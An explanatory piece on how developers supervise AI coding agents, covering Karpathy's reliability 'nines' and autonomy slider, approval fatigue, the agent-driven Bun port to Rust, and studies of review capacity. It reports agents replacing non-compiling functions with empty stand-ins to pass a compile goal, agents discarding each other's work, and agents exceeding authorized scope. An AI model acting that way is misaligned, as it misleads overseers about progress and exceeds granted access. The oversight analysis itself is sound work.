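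Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reported that NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished a software fix for the problem. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports a complaint about the speed of Tesla's driverless taxis in school zones. NHTSA hasn't decided whether to investigate.

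### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo car around 2014 and remembers the drive as essentially perfect. At the time, he thought a product was close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he used the ride to explain why a good demonstration is poor evidence of when a dependable product will arrive.

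A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability. A product might need 99%, 99.9% or more, and Karpathy claims that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there. By that estimate, a product that needs five nines (99.999%) still has about four fifths of the work left when it reaches 90%, though the 90% figure might suggest that only a tenth is left.

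For a developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a week, 90% reliability means two failures a week, 99% means one every five weeks, and 99.9% means about one a year. Karpathy thinks production software needs high reliability as much as driving does, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. He exempts casual projects where failure does little harm.

Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, progress need not be slow. Under Ord's model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, an agent needs a 50% time horizon of about 6.6 hours to complete a one-hour task with 90% reliability, 69 hours for 99% and 693 hours for 99.9%. Each additional nine requires a time horizon about ten times as long. METR's time horizon estimates rose 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. At that pace, agents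 would gain a nine roughly every 11 months.

That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. METR can't confidently measure reliability this high, and agents tend to fail the same tasks every time rather than fail at random. If the last failures come from tasks an agent doesn't know how to do, a longer average horizon may not remove them. Karpathy's account is also limited evidence, since it is one engineer's summary of his experience and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had gained.

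Software also has an advantage over driving because a patch can wait. A car turning into oncoming traffic has to be reliable at that moment, but a software team can get some of the reliability it needs from tests and review before the code reaches anyone, provided those checks don't miss the same errors as the agent. Unlike a driver on a freeway, who can't stop the traffic to think, the developer can also decide how much the agent does between checks, which Karpathy calls an "autonomy slider".

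## How much freedom to give a coding tool, and how to check its work

A developer can set Karpathy's autonomy slider anywhere between approving a few words at a time and reading nothing until the agent has finished. Many coding tools offer several of these settings, and developers often combine them. The setting determines what the developer sees, and so which mistakes they can catch.

### What the developer sees at each setting

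| What the developer approves | What they see | What they decide | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single suggestions | The next few words or lines in the open file | Whether to keep the suggestion | Effects on other files |
| Each edit | The lines to remove and add in one place | Whether to apply, correct or refuse the edit | Edits the agent should have made but didn't |
| A plan | A list of steps before any code exists | Whether the approach is right | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
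| Risky commands | A command that deletes files, for example | Whether the command may run | Wrong code, and one harmful command among many harmless ones |
| The finished change | The whole patch and the test results | Whether to merge, return or discard it | Subtle mistakes in a long patch |

In the earlier example, an agent adds a discount to invoices but never opens the report module, which calculates the same totals separately. A developer who approves each edit sees reasonable changes to the invoice module, and nothing on the screen shows that the report module needs changing too. A plan that lists only the invoice module gives them a better chance to notice the omission, provided they know the report module exists. The finished patch also gives them a better chance, but by then the agent has done all the work.

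Reviewing a plan before approving it is also a quick way to catch a fix in the wrong place. In the Matplotlib resolution bug, the best agent edited four files of display code when the fault was in the code for saving figures. A maintainer who had read its plan might have stopped it before it made any edits.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, and that this causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose an agent asks 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do damage. The developer would see a harmful request about once every 17 working days, after approving about a thousand harmless ones. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of uneventful monitoring.

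A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a coding agent can reach. It makes most permission requests unnecessary, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Claude Code also has a setting that skips all permission requests, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which agents had exceeded their authorized scope. An agent that writes excellent patches may still use a password or server without authorization, so reviewing its patches can't replace limiting its access.

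Some people don't even read the finished change. In vibe coding, as Pimenova and colleagues describe it, people improvise their checks and correct the AI only when the result differs from what they wanted. Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 and argued for much closer supervision four months later.

### Karpathy's case for small steps

Karpathy presented the slider in June 2025 at a startup event. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) collects the slides and attendees' notes. One example was the code editor Cursor, where the slider runs from completing a line with the Tab key to a full agent mode. Another was the search tool Perplexity, which offers a quick search, a longer one and a "deep research" mode.

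He described the work as a loop in which the AI generates something and a person verifies it, and argued for making this loop fast. Toolmakers can make each result easy to check, and users can keep each result small by holding the AI "on a tight leash". He thought this was necessary because of the gap between a good demonstration and a dependable product, a gap he later described to Patel.

Small steps save time overall when they reduce rework by more than they add to checking. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent needs three minutes for each. Checking the steps one at a time takes two minutes each, or twenty in total, while checking all ten together takes ten minutes because the developer switches attention only once. A mistake means repeating one step if the developer checks every step, but starting the whole task again if they check only at the end.

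If each step has a 5% chance of a mistake, the task takes an average of 53 minutes with a check after every step and 67 minutes with one check at the end. If the chance is 1%, it takes 51 minutes with ten checks and 44 with one. The two approaches take the same time at a mistake rate of about 2.5% per step, so a fairly small improvement in the model can make longer runs the better choice. The calculation assumes that every check finds every mistake. In practice, a developer will probably miss more in a long patch, which favors small steps. But they can do other work while a 30-minute run finishes, which favors checking less often.

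Karpathy began delegating much more of his coding to AI agents within a few months. In October 2025 he said of agents that "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and gave about 80% of it to agents in December. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some qualifications. He later described the older tools more favorably, as having been "kind of helpful", in a 2026 interview that Dubach summarizes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

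He still advises anyone working on code that matters to watch the models "like a hawk", according to The Decoder. He says the models now make subtle conceptual errors rather than simple syntax errors, such as building on a wrong assumption without checking it, or writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do. If he is right, a developer who gives an agent longer tasks needs better checks than before.

Karpathy also says he is slowly losing the ability to write code by hand, which is only one programmer's impression but matches the loss of skill Bainbridge feared in operators. He points out that reading and writing code are different abilities, so a developer might remain a good reviewer after losing some skill at writing.

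### Porting Bun in 11 days

The strongest case for long runs comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and Bun's users kept hitting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs. In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and he merged the result after 11 days. Sumner (2026) describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

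Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. More agents worked out when the program should free the memory behind each data field and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

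In each group of agents, one wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once.

Nobody could have read the final change in that time. It added just over a million lines, which would take a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions of Bun. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests included almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the port after confirming that the tests had really run and that every test passed on six platforms.

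Sumner supervised the runs, spending most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the project ran commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, he asked agents to make all the code compile, and they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. A team that measured progress only by compiler errors would have counted this as progress. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

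By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. One of them came from a line that checks a result and, as part of the check, adds a file to a list. The Rust compiler removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the program no longer added the file, and the feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it failed in some projects. Someone comparing the two versions would have seen almost identical lines, and developers running the debug version would have seen the feature work.

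Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes, compared with these 19 faults. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port. Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet. This supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the port, but doesn't show how well it works.

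Unlike most programming tasks, the port started with an old program that already defined the right behavior in almost every case, so the agents had few design decisions to make. It also had tests that existed before the agents started and didn't depend on the code they wrote. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, and the agent that writes it often writes its tests too. An expert who had built the original program was there to notice odd results, and Sumner treated the merge as a step before release, which left time to find faults.

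This is also one success reported by an employee of the company that sells the model. Teams whose ports failed have less reason to write about them. Still, the case is good evidence that strong independent tests can replace much of the line-by-line code review when agents translate an existing program.

### How coding differs from driving

Driving terms don't fit the Bun port well, because nobody supervises 64 cars at once. The table compares the two kinds of supervision.

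| | Partly automated driving | Programming with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to step in | Seconds | Usually hours or days before release |
| Trying the result first | Not possible on the road | Tests, or a trial on a copy of the system |
| Undoing a mistake | Not possible after a crash | Often possible for code, less so for data |
| When a serious mistake shows | Usually at once | Sometimes months later |
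| Amount to supervise | One car | As many agents as the developer starts |
| Conditions for dependable use | The maker defines them | The developer usually has to find out |

Developers usually have time to check a coding tool's work, ways to test it, and the ability to undo mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls software "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight", because people can test, compare and review it before release. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the sampled actions were in software engineering. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions without being able to see what happened outside each exchange.

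A team can reverse a mistake only after someone notices it. If an agent introduces a rounding error into a billing program, the program may keep running for months with no obvious sign of a problem. Version control (the system that stores earlier versions of the code) can restore the old program in a minute, but it can't correct three months of wrong invoices.

Sumner's three-file trial tested whether the agents were dependable on his task. Other developers can do the same, for instance by having an agent convert two of 40 similar files and reading both closely before it converts the other 38. This works only if the two files are typical of the rest.

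Evidence from driving is therefore more useful for judging whether people stay alert than for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. It also offers little help with the growing problem of developers having more work to check than time to check it.

### How developers supervise agents in practice

In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

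Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval unless the user changes the setting, so newcomers may not have changed it yet. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks that need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who had poor results probably stopped long before reaching that many.

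A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users catch more mistakes. Users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted about 3% of turns to correct Claude or give it context. They may have caught other mistakes after a turn ended, which these figures don't count. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so waiting for the end was often reasonable.

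Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. This is better than asking at random, but the models Trinh and colleagues tested failed to ask most of the necessary questions.

Anthropic believes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. When its own staff used Claude, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic benefits when customers let its product do more.

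Usage logs can't show whether anyone read the code, but observation can. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 professional developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of experience. The research took place between August and October 2025, before the models that changed Karpathy's mind.

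Two of the 13 developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, a typical prompt covered about two steps. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change. Some then told the agent what to correct, while others fixed the code themselves because that was quicker than explaining the correction.

Three developers were working outside their field and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behavior instead, and two of them refused to let it install extra software. One of the three was building a login system, where a mistake could let strangers in. The developers least able to judge the code were thus also the ones who read it least. (The last of the 13 wrote his own code and used the agent mainly for explanations.)

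The 13 developers were a small group, and they may have checked more carefully because researchers were watching. The survey covered people active in AI-related projects, who probably like the tools more than most. Even so, none said agents were suitable for fully autonomous work. They reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time when asked about their latest task.

### More changes than people can review

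Close review is harder to keep up when everyone in a company uses agents. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly met that goal after ten months, and by then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

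The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. The next table converts these percentages into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
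| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers wrote comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before, a slightly larger increase than in the number of reviewers. But the amount of code that no person had reviewed grew to roughly nine times its earlier level. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all.

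Reviewing AI-written code also took longer. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision.

Code quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures miss many kinds of defects. A team reverses a change only when someone has noticed a problem, so if fewer people read the code, reversals could fall even if the code got worse. The company is also unusual in having no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

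AI reviewers can take over some of the reading, as they did for Bun, but they are less independent than they may appear. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that share a strong model tend to fail on the same tasks. If models also tend to overlook the same faults, a reviewer that runs on the model that wrote the code will miss some mistakes for the same reason the model made them. Giving the reviewer a fresh context, as Sumner did, hides the earlier reasoning from it but doesn't remove this shared weakness. A different model, or a test that someone wrote before the change, should be a more independent check.

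### Choosing supervision for three tasks

A team that can't read everything closely has to decide where close reading matters most. The answer depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake (e), how good the available check is, and what an undetected mistake would cost. If a check takes m minutes and catches a share c of mistakes, and a missed mistake costs L minutes of later work, the expected cost is:

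m + e(1 − c)L

A coding tool might be asked to edit documentation, do a refactoring that changes how 40 calls in 15 files work, or carry out a database migration that restructures the tables holding a company's customer records. Agents fail more often on scattered changes like the refactoring.

| | Documentation edit | Scattered refactoring | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 3% | 30% | 10% |
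| Cost of a missed mistake | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| Quick check | Skim it: 2 minutes, catches 80% | Run the tests: 5 minutes, catches 70% | Run the tests: 5 minutes, catches 50% |
| Thorough check | Compare it with the code: 15 minutes, catches 95% | Run the tests and read every hunk: 65 minutes, catches 90% | Read every line and rehearse on a copy of the data: 2 hours, catches 95% |
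| Expected cost, no check | 1 minute | 180 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Expected cost, quick check | 2 minutes | 59 minutes | 605 minutes |
| Expected cost, thorough check | 15 minutes | 83 minutes | 180 minutes |

The inputs are invented, but they show why a single rule for all three tasks would work badly. The refactoring is three times as likely to go wrong as the migration, yet it needs less human review because its mistakes do less damage and the existing tests catch more of them. Those tests still apply after a refactoring, as they did for Bun. For the documentation edit, even a two-minute skim takes slightly more time than it saves.

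The developer could let the agent finish the documentation edit and glance at the result. For the refactoring, they could approve a plan that lists all 40 calls, have the agent run the tests after each group of files, and read only the edits that depart from the usual pattern. For the migration, they could approve the plan, read every line of the script, test it on a copy of the database, and then run it on the real database themselves instead of giving the agent access.

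The survey responses in Huang and colleagues agree with this. Twenty respondents called agents suitable for documentation and none called them unsuitable. For general refactoring, 18 called them suitable and 3 unsuitable, but for complex refactoring or improving a program's architecture, 1 called them suitable and 4 unsuitable. All eight who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work considered agents unsuitable for it.

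Changing one input can change the best choice. If the project's tests caught fewer than about 57% of mistakes in the refactoring, reading every hunk would become worthwhile. METR's reviews are a reason not to assume that tests catch a high share of mistakes, although many of the rejected patches had problems with quality rather than function. A documentation edit can also be riskier than it looks. If the page tells customers which command deletes old backups, a missed mistake could take far more than 30 minutes to fix.

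Making a mistake easier to reverse can help more than looking harder for it. Suppose a 15-minute backup before the migration cuts the time lost to a missed mistake from 200 hours to 20. The expected total time with only the quick check then falls from 605 minutes to 80, well below the 180 minutes for the thorough check without a backup. But the backup helps this much only if someone notices the damage soon. After three weeks, restoring it would also erase three weeks of new orders, and the time lost could rise back toward 200 hours. The formula also includes only the team's own time, so a company whose customers would bear part of the harm has good reason to do the thorough check as well.
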